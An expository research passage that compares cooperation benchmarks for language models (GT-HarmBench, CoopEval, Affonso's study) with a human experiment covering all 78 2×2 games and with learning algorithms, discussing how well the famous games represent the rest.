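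The objection is right about actions. A rate of cooperation that changes from game to game is not evidence against a disposition, and an agent that cooperated in every game regardless of payoffs would be a poor example of concern for others. A useful test fits one stable parameter to choices in some games and checks whether it predicts choices in the remaining games. The remaining games must be kept out of the fitting because a model with enough parameters can fit almost any set of choices after the fact.

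The test can be demanding even with little data. If an agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and expects random play, its θ must be above 0.5. A researcher can then predict its action in 103 of the other 143 perspectives. In 71 of them it should choose the action that gives the other player the larger total, and in 32 it should follow its own payoff because θ makes no difference. There would be no reason to expect an agent that had only learned to cooperate in the well-known dilemmas to match these predictions. If an agent didn't match them, a researcher would still have to try other stable rules, such as the near-equal split, before concluding that it had no disposition.

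Abels and colleagues ran a test of this kind, though not on 2×2 games. They had three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play three dilemmas against scripted partners. In one, the players contribute to a public good. In another, they risk a loss if their joint contribution is too small, and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The models also answered 15 sets of allocation questions like those used to measure social value orientation. From the choices, the researchers estimated weights for the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, along with parameters for short-sighted planning and random error.

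In the allocation questions, all three models weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own (θ ≈ 1). In all three games the weight was close to zero, so the models played far less generously than their answers suggested. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers implied. The estimated weight on inequality was near zero in both settings, so these models didn't look like near-equal splitters.

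Prediction from one game to another worked better. Models of behaviour fitted in one dilemma generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark based on perfect adherence to the priorities in the language model's instructions. But the language models in this test had been assigned one of 23 characters, such as someone who cares only about their own earnings, so part of what carried over was obedience to the same prompt rather than a disposition of the models' own. The near-zero weights are better evidence of such a disposition, since they come from runs without a character and recur in all three games. That evidence is still limited, because each game had only one wording and all three were dilemmas about shared costs and benefits.

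## The few games used in tests of AI cooperation

The three dilemmas that Abels and colleagues used are typical of the field. Even before language models, researchers seldom tested AI agents for cooperation on more than a handful of games, and they still seldom do. The Prisoner's Dilemma is almost always among them.

### How the habit arose

In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a computer tournament in which other researchers' programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous action. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe later work in *CoopEval*. In the 1990s, researchers had learning algorithms play the same game. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error,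 to social dilemmas. Their *sequential social dilemmas* last for many steps, so an agent cooperates or defects through a series of actions rather than a single choice. By 2024, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS was testing language models on dilemmas described in words.

Tests varied the agents and settings more than the underlying conflict. Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, sequential dilemmas have one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues point out that this makes it fairly easy for people who train agents separately to end up with compatible ones.

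*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier tests of language models, six of which contain ten or fewer strategic situations. The other two are TMGBench, with 720, and a study of repeated games by Akata and colleagues, with 144. GT-HarmBench itself has 1,535 situations, but they are stories built on only six games.

### GT-HarmBench: six games told as safety scenarios

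Cobben and colleagues started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties acting strategically, matched each with one or more of the six games, and wrote a story for each match. In one story, two rival defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Filtering for realism and the right game structure left 1,535 stories.

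A language model reads each story twice, once from each side, and recommends an action each time. The scenario counts as a success if the two recommendations lead to the outcome with the largest total payoff. The 15 models succeeded in 61% of scenarios on average, but the success rate varied greatly by game.

| Game | Scenarios | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
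| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Claude 4.5 Opus had the best overall result (87%) and Qwen3 30B the worst (33%). Some of the failures in these tests are not failures to cooperate. In Battle of the Sexes, two well-meaning players can still choose different options, and in Coordination the result depends heavily on whether both pick the option listed first.

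The researchers also tried adding a sentence or two to the stories to improve the results. A recommendation from a trusted mediator helped most, raising average success by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, two of the additions made the results worse. The share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 26% when a message said that the other side intended to swerve, and to 38% when a binding contract committed the other side to swerving. Each model expected the other side to swerve, so it went straight. With ranks as payoff amounts, only an agent that weights the other player's payoff above its own (θ above 1) would swerve for an opponent who is certain to swerve. Much of the apparent cooperation in Chicken may therefore have been an attempt to avoid a crash.

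### CoopEval: what makes selfish models cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether changing the rules can make self-interested agents cooperate. They used four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player Trust game, a three-player Public Goods game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. They used the Stag Hunt as a baseline. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, played in every combination and did not see the names of the games or actions.

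The researchers compared four mechanisms. In *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. In *reputation*, the partners change but can see each other's records. In *mediation*, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they know in advance. In *contracts*, players agree to payments between them that depend on what each one does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

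In the table below, the score for the dilemmas is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The Stag Hunt column shows the average number of points out of 5, which is what each hunter gets when both hunt the stag.

| Mechanism | Score in the four dilemmas | Points in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 4.79 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 4.96 |
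| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 4.33 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts worked best in the dilemmas and reputation worst, but the order was almost exactly reversed in the Stag Hunt, probably because its players need only enough confidence in each other, which a good record can provide. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the complications contracts add were too much for the weaker models. A designer who had tested the mechanisms only on the dilemmas would have chosen contracts, the least useful mechanism for the Stag Hunt.

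The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. The dilemma score then rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism.

Each mechanism can provably support, under suitable conditions, any outcome that is better for all players than some equilibrium of the original game. Counting only equilibria in which no player randomizes, 10 of the 78 games have such an outcome. The proof doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defection by everyone remains an equilibrium.

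The near-total defection without a mechanism is weak evidence about the models' dispositions, because Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points. A model that would otherwise take its partner's points into account had been told not to. The instruction makes sense for their question, which was whether selfish agents can sustain cooperation.

### The comparison across providers and generations

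Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave the models no such instruction. The study covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of them played for ten rounds with the end announced in advance. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, which were more capable, played only the scripted opponents. The models made 826,990 decisions in total.

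The cooperation rate is the share of cooperative choices in ten of the games: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. It ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike on competitive and coordination measures. In the coordination games, for example, players' choices matched in 62% to 85% of rounds.

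Cooperation also fell across generations of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An overall rate can also hide different strategies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but in none in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds.

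The trends at OpenAI and Google are fairly solid because all those models faced the same mix of opponents. Anthropic's results are harder to interpret. Cooperation rose from about 40% for the two Haiku models to about 70% for the Sonnet and Opus models, but the Haiku models also played other language models, while the larger ones played only scripts. The mix of opponents matters because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. More cooperative opponents would have raised its cooperation rate without any change in its disposition.

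The finding that models converge on coordination depends partly on how Affonso measures coordination. Affonso counts two Stag Hunt players who both chase rabbits as coordinated because their choices match, even though both would have done better by hunting the stag together. In GT-HarmBench, where only the better outcome counts as success, success rates in the Stag Hunt ranged from 20% to 85%.

One version of the Prisoner's Dilemma also has a scoring problem. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while exploiting a cooperator gives the exploiter 7 and the cooperator 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

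### Where the games fall among the 78

The table below places each game in these three tests by its ranks if the researchers give them, and by its name if they don't. Eleven of Affonso's 38 games are clearly 2×2 games, but only five of these are different, because several are the same game with different payoffs.

| Name in the test | Cobben and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues | Affonso | Place among the 78 |
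|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Yes | 4 versions | Prisoner's Dilemma (symmetric) |
| Chicken | Yes | | 2 versions | Chicken (symmetric) |
| Stag Hunt | | Baseline | 2 versions | Stag Hunt (symmetric) |
| Stag Hunt | Yes | | | Assurance (symmetric) |
| No Conflict | Yes | | | Concord, Harmony or Peace (symmetric) |
| Trust | | Yes | | Asymmetric Dilemma (asymmetric) |
| Coordination | Yes | | | None: ties |
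| Battle of the Sexes | Yes | | 2 versions | None: ties |
| Matching Pennies | | | Yes | None: ties |
| Traveler's Dilemma, Public Goods | | Yes | | None: more actions or players |
| Other games | | | 27 games | None: mostly more actions, more players or moves in turn |

The names of games in these tests don't reliably identify which games are being used. In the instructions for writing GT-HarmBench's Stag Hunt stories, a player does better when both players choose the safe option than when only that player does, which is the order in Assurance. The test's later check on the payoffs also accepts the usual Stag Hunt order. The instructions for No Conflict rank one of the four outcomes too loosely to distinguish between three of the symmetric games.

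The Trust game is the Asymmetric Dilemma. One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns. The investor has Stag Hunt preferences, and the other player has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences.

Battle of the Sexes has a tie because both players get the same low payoff whether they fail to meet because both insisted or because both gave way. The game becomes Battle if both players would rather both give way than both insist, and Hero if they prefer the opposite.

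If No Conflict counts as one game, the three tests cover 6 of the 78 games, or about 8%. They include 5 of the 12 symmetric games but only 1 of the 66 asymmetric ones. They cover 7 of the 144 perspectives, or about 5%. Counting all three games that fit the No Conflict instructions would raise the total to 8 games. Either way, the tests leave out Deadlock, Compromise and all nine games without an equilibrium.

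The gaps limit how precisely the tests can measure a disposition. If the ranks are treated as payoff amounts and agents expect their opponent to choose at random, the seven perspectives can't distinguish an agent with a θ of 0.6 from one with a θ of 3.

### Whether cooperation carries over

The ranks of the payoffs alone don't determine what a model does, even in a single game. Several models appear in more than one test, so their behaviour can be compared across settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 75% of GT-HarmBench's Prisoner's Dilemmas and cooperated in about 70% of choices in Affonso's ten games, but defected consistently in CoopEval. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. CoopEval's instruction to maximise points is one likely cause. The wording also matters. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models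 they tested chose the equilibrium in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas on average.

GT-HarmBench is the best of the three for comparing games, because it tested each model on all six games in the same format. Across its 15 models, the published success rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma correlate at about 0.5 with those in Chicken and with those in the Stag Hunt. The correlation between Chicken and the Stag Hunt is only 0.06. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 18% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 85% of Stag Hunts, while GPT-5.2 succeeded in 59% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 31% of Stag Hunts.

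These correlations show that no single scale from uncooperative to cooperative fits all three games, and 15 models are too few to establish what would fit instead. A model could still have a stable disposition. For example, a selfish agent that trusts its partner should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate in the Stag Hunt, much as Gemini 3 Flash did.

Affonso's results are also mixed, and a model's tendency to cooperate in the dilemmas seems to extend to only some kinds of generosity. Trust followed a similar pattern to cooperation, with GPT-5 Nano at the bottom and Claude models at the top, but a model's cooperation rate did not predict how large a share it demanded in bargaining games.

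### The case for a small set

Cobben and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a 2×2 game removes timing, reputation and private information, leaving only the conflict between individual and collective interests, and that a model's failure in such a simple setting is therefore informative. They add that symmetric games separate the decision to cooperate from differences in power or role. The games also correspond to familiar safety problems: the Prisoner's Dilemma to a race to build more capable AI, Chicken to brinkmanship, and the Stag Hunt to the adoption of safe practices.

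Familiar games are easy to interpret. Two human annotators, working only from the stories, agreed on which of the six games was being described in 26 of 30 cases. Scoring is also simple, because in every GT-HarmBench scenario except those based on Chicken, the same outcome has the largest total payoff, is best for the worse-off player and meets the Nash bargaining criterion.

The famous games also come with decades of human data, although they may not represent human play in general. Affonso cites a meta-study in which people cooperated in about 37% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and experiments on repeated games in which 10% to 20% still cooperated in the final round. The repeated-game figure is the better comparison because these models also played repeated games. It suggests that Claude Opus 4.6, at 56.9%, was unusually cooperative by human standards.

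### The case against

When all the scoring criteria favour the same outcome, a model's success doesn't show which criterion it follows. Such tests can identify models that fail to cooperate, but they are much less useful for predicting what successful models will do elsewhere.

Cobben and colleagues leave out half of the symmetric games because they regard them as variations on the same tensions as the six they include. Each included game has a *dual*, made by swapping the payoffs of the two outcomes in which the players act differently. Treating duals as variations is reasonable for Battle and Hero, but the dual of the Prisoner's Dilemma is Deadlock, which, as they acknowledge, has no dilemma. Chicken's dual is Compromise and the Stag Hunt's is Peace. In both of these duals, each player has a dominant action, which removes the uncertainty about the other player that makes the original games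 difficult. These easy games are useful as controls, because an agent that chooses "cooperate" as readily in Deadlock as in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be responding to the form of the problem instead of its payoffs.

Using famous games is itself a problem, because language models have probably read a great deal about them. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suggest that its frequent appearance in training data may be one reason. They hid the game's name, but its payoffs were still visible to the models. A model would have fewer memorised answers for an obscure asymmetric game.

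Cobben and colleagues expect their findings to transfer to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas, since the tension between individual and collective interests remains. That may be true where the cooperative outcome is still obvious. Asymmetry can also create a different problem, in which the players all want to cooperate but disagree about how.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated and that the players rank differently. Six of the 78 games are bargaining problems if we count only equilibria in which neither player randomizes. The three tests include just one of these six, Chicken, along with the tied version of Battle of the Sexes. Both games are symmetric, so players who can observe the same coin toss can easily solve the problem by letting it choose the equilibrium.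 This gives both players the same expected payoff and is optimal under every impartial standard of welfare, meaning one that ignores who gets which payoff.

Impartial standards can conflict in an asymmetric game, as they do over the Bach and Stravinsky concerts. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between reasonable standards *normative disagreement*. Impartial standards still exclude some outcomes. For example, if one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial standard favours the second.

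One paper shows that agents designed to cooperate can fail to do so when they follow different standards of welfare. One of the paper's algorithms, a generalised form of tit-for-tat, works out how both players would act under a chosen standard, follows its own part, and punishes a partner that departs from the plan. In a game designed to test this, two agents collect coins on a grid. Taking the shared coins together produces the largest total but benefits one agent more. Under a standard that values equality, the disadvantaged agent may sometimes take a coin for itself. A partner that aims for the largest total would treat this as defection and retaliate, although both agents are trying to cooperate.

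In one set of experiments, algorithms known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas failed in asymmetric bargaining problems. Agents that could switch between standards based on their partner's behaviour cooperated significantly more, but still failed in some cases. An agent that readily accepts its partner's standard is easy to exploit, while one that resists exploitation will sometimes fail to agree with an honest partner.

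The same kind of dispute can arise in the 78 games once their ranks have suitable payoff amounts. The game below pairs a row player with Chicken preferences and a column player with Battle preferences.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 1 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are (10, 2), which has the larger total, and (3, 4), which is better for the worse-off player. If the row player aims for the largest total and the column player wants to help whoever is worse off, they choose Bottom and Right, and both get nothing. Yet two agents with these aims would both cooperate in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas in GT-HarmBench.

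## People playing all 78 games

Most experiments with people have also used a few famous games, but Rapoport and his colleagues began to study others in the 1970s. Guyer and Rapoport's *2 × 2 games played once* (1972) dealt with single rounds of play, and *The 2 X 2 game* (1976), by Rapoport, Guyer and Gordon, is a book of more than 450 pages. Camilo Moore and colleagues credit the three with the first experiments on 2×2 games sorted by type: pure conflict, common interest, and mixed motives, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

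Their own study, published in March 2026, sorts all 78 games by what people choose in them. The economist Martin Shubik had piloted a similar design at a game theory festival in Stony Brook. He proposed the experiment to a colleague, who told Nagel about it more than ten years later.

### The experiment

Camilo Moore and colleagues recruited 450 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant made all 144 choices as the row player, which covered both sides of every asymmetric game. They never learned what anyone else had chosen, so they couldn't adjust to other people's behaviour.

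A purely random order might have put similar games in a row, and someone who met several games with a shared best outcome might have started to expect one every time. To prevent this, the researchers wrote each perspective as an eight-digit number of its payoffs, sorted the numbers, and cut the list into 16 bins of nine. Every block of 16 choices contained one perspective from each bin. They made 15 such sequences and gave each to 30 people. They also randomly swapped the labels of one player's actions so that the cooperative action was not always in the same place.

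The ranks from 1 to 4 counted as points. Participants received £1.70 plus £2 for each point of their average score in three randomly chosen games, which came to £7.02 on average. A point in any one game was therefore worth about 1.4 pence on average. The median decision took 4.5 seconds. Such low stakes and quick decisions probably favour simple rules over long chains of reasoning.

Making so many choices could tire people, so the researchers added two 30-second breaks and compared the first, middle and last third of the session. The share of people best described by each rule of behaviour hardly changed. The researchers had also run a pilot in which 960 other people made only 44 choices each. They calculated a 90% confidence interval around the pilot's result for each perspective, and the main result fell inside it for 101 of the 144 perspectives (70%). Because both results contain sampling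 error, one would expect only about 80% to fall inside even if the two groups behaved identically. The longer session may therefore have had a small effect, but the differences had no consistent direction, and the pilot also differed in its pay and its mix of games.

### How one swap can change behaviour

Camilo Moore and colleagues link two neighbouring games (games one swap apart) if the share of people choosing each action differs by at most 5 percentage points between them. Games connected by a chain of links form a *similarity class*.

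The paper describes this as an equivalence test, which would require the data to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. With 450 people and the paper's 99.9% confidence level, that would be possible only if fewer than about one person in ten chose differently in the two games. But the researchers seem to have linked neighbours unless the data showed a difference of more than 5 points. If so, a break between two classes rests on strong evidence, while a link may only mean that the evidence for a break was weak.

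The next two games show a break. In the first, the row player has the preferences of Coordination and the column player has those of Assurance. The percentages are the shares of people who chose each action.

| | Left (50%) | Right (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (87%)** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom (13%)** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Swapping the column player's 1 and 2 turns this game into Coordination.

| | Left (85%) | Right (15%) |
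|---|---|---|
| **Top (85%)** | 4, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom (15%)** | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |

Both games have the same two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. But column players split evenly in the first game and overwhelmingly chose left in the second. Level-1 play, which is the best response to an opponent who plays randomly, explains the change. In the first game, the column player's payoffs add up to 5 in each column, so a level-1 player has no reason to prefer either. In the second, they add up to 6 on the left and 4 on the right. The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, and row players behaved almost identically.

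### The eight classes

The procedure produces eight classes, which the paper labels A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. The A classes roughly follow from how many steps of reasoning a game requires, but the B classes don't fit that pattern.

| Class | Games | Members | How people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 36 | 20 games with two dominant actions, 15 with one, and Coordination | At least 67% took the level-1 action |
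| A2 | 22 | 18 games with one dominant action, Chicken, two other games with two equilibria, and one with none | One player's choices were concentrated, the other's more divided |
| A3 | 2 | Battle, and Battle paired with Chicken | Level-1 play leads to neither equilibrium |
| A4 | 8 | The other games without an equilibrium | Choices leaned towards the level-1 actions |
| B1 | 4 | The Prisoner's Dilemma and three games in which one player has its preferences | More people gave up the equilibrium action than in A1 |
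| B2 | 3 | The Stag Hunt, Assurance, and the two paired | Close to an even split |
| B3 | 2 | Hero paired with Battle or with Chicken | A slight lean towards one equilibrium |
| B4 | 1 | Hero | Most insisted on the equilibrium they preferred, so pairs tended to miss both |

About 30% of people cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% in the meta-study that Affonso cites. The game's class, B1, includes three of the four games whose only equilibrium is Pareto-dominated. The fourth is in A2 and pairs a player who has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences with one who has Coordination preferences. The Coordination player's payoffs add up to 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so even a selfish level-1 player would cooperate in that role. The remaining game in B1 has an equilibrium that gives one player 4 and the other 2, while another outcome gives them 3 each. People seem to have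 reacted to this unequal split much as they did to the mutual loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

B2 has a different source of difficulty. The game below pairs a Stag Hunt row player with an Assurance column player.

| | Left (52%) | Right (48%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (52%)** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom (48%)** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both players get their best outcome at the top left, but a player who aims for it alone gets 1. Each player's two actions have the same total payoff, 5, so a level-1 player has no reason to prefer either unless caution also counts. About half the participants took the risk of aiming for the top left. If they had been paired at random, only about 27% of pairs would have reached it.

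The six games where the players rank two equilibria in opposite order fall into four classes (A2, A3, B3 and B4), so people evidently don't treat bargaining problems as one kind of game. In Hero, each player's preferred action has the larger total, and most people took it. In Chicken, both actions have the same total, but only going straight can bring the worst outcome.

Membership of the same class doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. This game belongs to A4:

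| | Left (39%) | Right (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (24%)** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom (76%)** | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |

Swapping the column player's 1 and 2 raises the share choosing left from 39% to 82%. This change is larger than the one that separated the two coordination games above, yet both versions are in A4 because a chain of other games connects them. Camilo Moore and colleagues use the same pair to show how a small reform could help both players. The swap raises the row player's average payoff from 2.3 to 3.0 and the column player's from 2.6 to 3.1, without creating an equilibrium.

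### The rule behind most choices

Ordinary level-1 play does not determine a choice when a player's two actions have equal total payoffs. With payoffs of 1 to 4, this happens when one action can bring 4 or 1 and the other 3 or 2. The researchers therefore use a risk-averse version, in which the player chooses the action that can bring 3 or 2 because its payoffs are closer together.

This rule predicts the most common choice in 136 of the 144 perspectives (94%). The two near-equal split rules, one favouring the player who is choosing and one favouring the other player, are each right in 104. Aiming for the largest sum is right in 86. Nash equilibrium is right in 95, but it gives a single action in only 108 perspectives, and the paper counts the rest as misses.

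Ordinary level-1 play is right in all 96 perspectives where the totals differ, so the risk-averse rule's eight failures must all be among the 48 ties. The cautious action was the most common choice in the other 40 ties. In each of the eight failures, the majority chose the action that leads to both the near-equal split and the largest sum.

Breaking ties in the other player's favour would explain the majority's choices no better than caution does. One action gives the other player a larger total in 32 of the 48 ties, and in half of these that action is the riskier one. A player who broke ties generously would therefore match the majority in at most 24 of the 32, while a cautious player would match it in at least 24. The typical player seems to care mainly about their own payoff and avoid risk. But this describes only the majority in each perspective, and a substantial minority can choose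 differently, such as the 30% who cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The majority's choices don't reveal a preference for equality over efficiency either. A near-equal splitter and a sum-maximiser choose differently in eight perspectives. Both rules predicted the majority's choice wherever level-1 play failed to, so level-1 play must have predicted it in all eight. Level-1 play agrees with the near-equal split in four of them and with the largest sum in the other four.

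Level-1 play explains individual choices better than it explains the breaks between classes. To explain the breaks, the researchers also use higher levels. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and chooses the best reply, a level-3 player expects a level-2 opponent, and so on. In 45 games, both players reach an equilibrium after one step. In 18 games, one of them needs a second step. In the remaining 15 games, players at the same level never reach an equilibrium. Six of these games have two equilibria, and the other nine have none.

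These four groups resemble A1 to A4. They score 0.68 against the observed classes on a standard index of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Groups based on Nash equilibrium score 0.36, and groups based on the near-equal split score 0.03. The near-equal split still helps to explain the four breakaway classes, where it competes with the level-1 action or does not single out one equilibrium.

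### People who mix two rules

Camilo Moore and colleagues also looked for the rule that best described each participant. Risk-averse level-1 play was the most common rule, and about 15% of people were closest to one of the near-equal split rules. People in both groups often departed from their main rule, and then tended to follow the other one. For most of them, the two rules together account for more than 90% of choices.

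That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random choices would match the combined rules about 67% of the time. The scores above imply that the two rules recommend the same action in 96 perspectives and different actions in 48. Since each choice has only two options, a random choice would always agree with one of the rules in those 48, and would agree with both in about half of the other 96.

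Still, random mistakes can't explain the result. Suppose a person departs from level-1 play in 36 perspectives. If these were random mistakes spread over the whole session, about 12 would fall where the near-equal split favors the other action, and the combined rules would fit 83% of the person's choices. To get above 90%, at least 22 of the 36 would have to fall there. People seem to depart from level-1 play mainly for reasons of fairness or efficiency.

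The researchers conclude that participants lie on a spectrum between the two rules instead of belonging to two separate types. This matters for any classification of people into types, including one with five types based on symmetric games. A person labelled "level-1" may choose the near-equal split in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a person labelled a near-equal splitter may choose the selfish action in other games. The label identifies the rule that fits most of a person's choices, but the exceptions may be concentrated in the games researchers use to measure cooperation.

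The researchers repeated the grouping for different sets of people to find out who produced the breakaway classes. Those best described by level-1 play put all 78 games into one class, partly because the researchers selected them for fitting a rule that implies a single class. Those best described by higher levels produced almost the same classes as the full sample, although their rules don't predict B1 to B4. This result is better evidence that individuals mix rules, because differences between levels of reasoning can't explain B1 to B4.

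A mixture could still be a stable disposition if each person consistently switched rules in the same kinds of game. The experiment doesn't show whether people did this. Under the combined score, either action counts as a match in a third of the perspectives, so the score doesn't predict what a person will do there. Each group stayed about the same size across the three parts of the session, but people could have moved between groups in both directions. A stronger test would estimate each person's mixture from half of their choices and use it to predict the other half.

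### Whether the famous games represent the rest

Camilo Moore and colleagues point out that four of the best-known games belong to small classes. They argue that if the 78 games are representative of the interactions people have in life, behaviour in these four is a poor guide to how people play in general.

The game they call Battle of the Sexes is Hero. Battle, which often goes by the same name, is in a class of two games. Matching Pennies has tied payoffs, so a similar game without an equilibrium replaces it. The last column below shows how often each class would occur if the payoff ranks were random, so asymmetric games count double.

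| Famous game | Games in its class | Share of the 78 | Share with random ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Battle of the Sexes (Hero) | 1 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Matching Pennies (stand-in) | 8 | 10.3% | 11.1% |

The four classes are a small minority by either way of counting, with 16 of the 78 games between them. But real-life payoffs aren't random, and the paper has no evidence on how often people meet each game. If each of the 16 games occurred about four times as often as each of the other 62, the four classes would make up half of all interactions. The Prisoner's Dilemma's class would reach half by itself only if each of its games were about 18 times as common as each game outside the class.

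A set of famous games would look far more representative if it included Chicken and Coordination. Chicken is as much a classic as the Stag Hunt, and it belongs to A2, which contains 22 of the 78 games (28%). Coordination is in the largest class.

Class size is also an imperfect measure of how unusual behaviour in a game is. About 70% of people defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as level-1 play predicts. In some A1 games, the share following level-1 play was as low as 67%, so at least as many people departed from it. The 70–30 split in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not unusual among the 78 games, but the game is in a separate class because behaviour changes sharply between it and its neighbours in A1.

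The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that the rate of cooperation in a famous game can be a poor guide to behaviour in a game that differs by a single swap. But the famous games are not entirely different from the rest, because one simple rule predicts the most common choice in almost every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The same games with other payoffs

Participants saw only payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. To see whether the results extend to other amounts, the researchers used an experiment by Zhu and co-authors with random payoffs from 0 to 50. They selected the games that had the same payoff ranks and the same level-1 and higher-level predictions as one of four coordination games from their own study, including the three shown above. They then checked whether the choice shares in these games fell in the expected range.

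The paper reports success in 38 of 40 games. Its breakdown by class gives 19 of 20 for A1, 15 of 16 for A2, and 3 of 3 for B2, for a total of 37 of 39. One successful game seems to be missing from either the breakdown or the explanation of the total, but the success rate is about 95% either way.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The expected ranges were wide. For B2, anything from 25% to 75% counted as a success for each player. The four games are only about 5% of the 78, and all of them have an outcome that both players like best, so the comparison includes no Prisoner's Dilemma and no bargaining problem. More importantly, the researchers left out games in which the new amounts changed what level-1 or higher-level players would do, and the size of the payoffs should matter most in those games. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a much more valuable stag switches level-1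 play from the rabbit to the stag. The comparison suggests that behaviour carries over to new amounts when the predictions of these rules stay the same, but it doesn't show that behaviour depends on the ranks alone.

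## Learning algorithms compared on every game

The people in that experiment faced each choice once and never learned what anyone else had done. Researchers usually test learning algorithms in repeated play, where two players play the same game many times and can react to each other's earlier moves. Two studies from before language models tested algorithms this way on the full set of games. In 2012, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran five algorithms on the 78 games, and in 2018 Crandall and colleagues published a ranking of 25 algorithms on the 144 versions. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) did not limit the number of actions, so no test could cover every game.

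### Five algorithms that had not met before

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy were interested in *ad hoc teams*, in which agents must work together without agreeing on anything beforehand. Earlier researchers had mostly tested learning algorithms against copies of themselves. In this study, each algorithm also played the other four, and all of them kept learning throughout.

- *JAL* (joint action learning) counts how often its partner chooses each action and picks its own best reply.
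- *CJAL* (conditional joint action learning) keeps a separate count for each of its own actions, so it estimates how often the partner cooperates when it cooperates and when it defects.
- *WoLF-PHC* ("win or learn fast") gradually shifts its choices towards whatever pays better, and does so faster when it is losing.
- *RegMat* (regret matching) favours actions that would have earned more in past rounds.
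- *NashQ* learns both players' payoffs and plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, whatever the partner does.

CJAL's method resembles the reasoning about similar opponents in the Haifa revision of the taxonomy. If the two players have tended to make the same choice, CJAL may cooperate even where defection is dominant.

Each pair of algorithms played every game 50 times, half with the sides swapped, and each play lasted 100,000 rounds. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy scored the last fifth of the rounds, using the ranks as payoffs. *Welfare* is the sum of the two players' average payoffs, and *fairness* is their product. A play counts as an equilibrium if neither player could gain more than 5% by changing strategy. It counts as Pareto-optimal if the average payoffs are within 0.1 of the best combinations available, including mixtures of outcomes.

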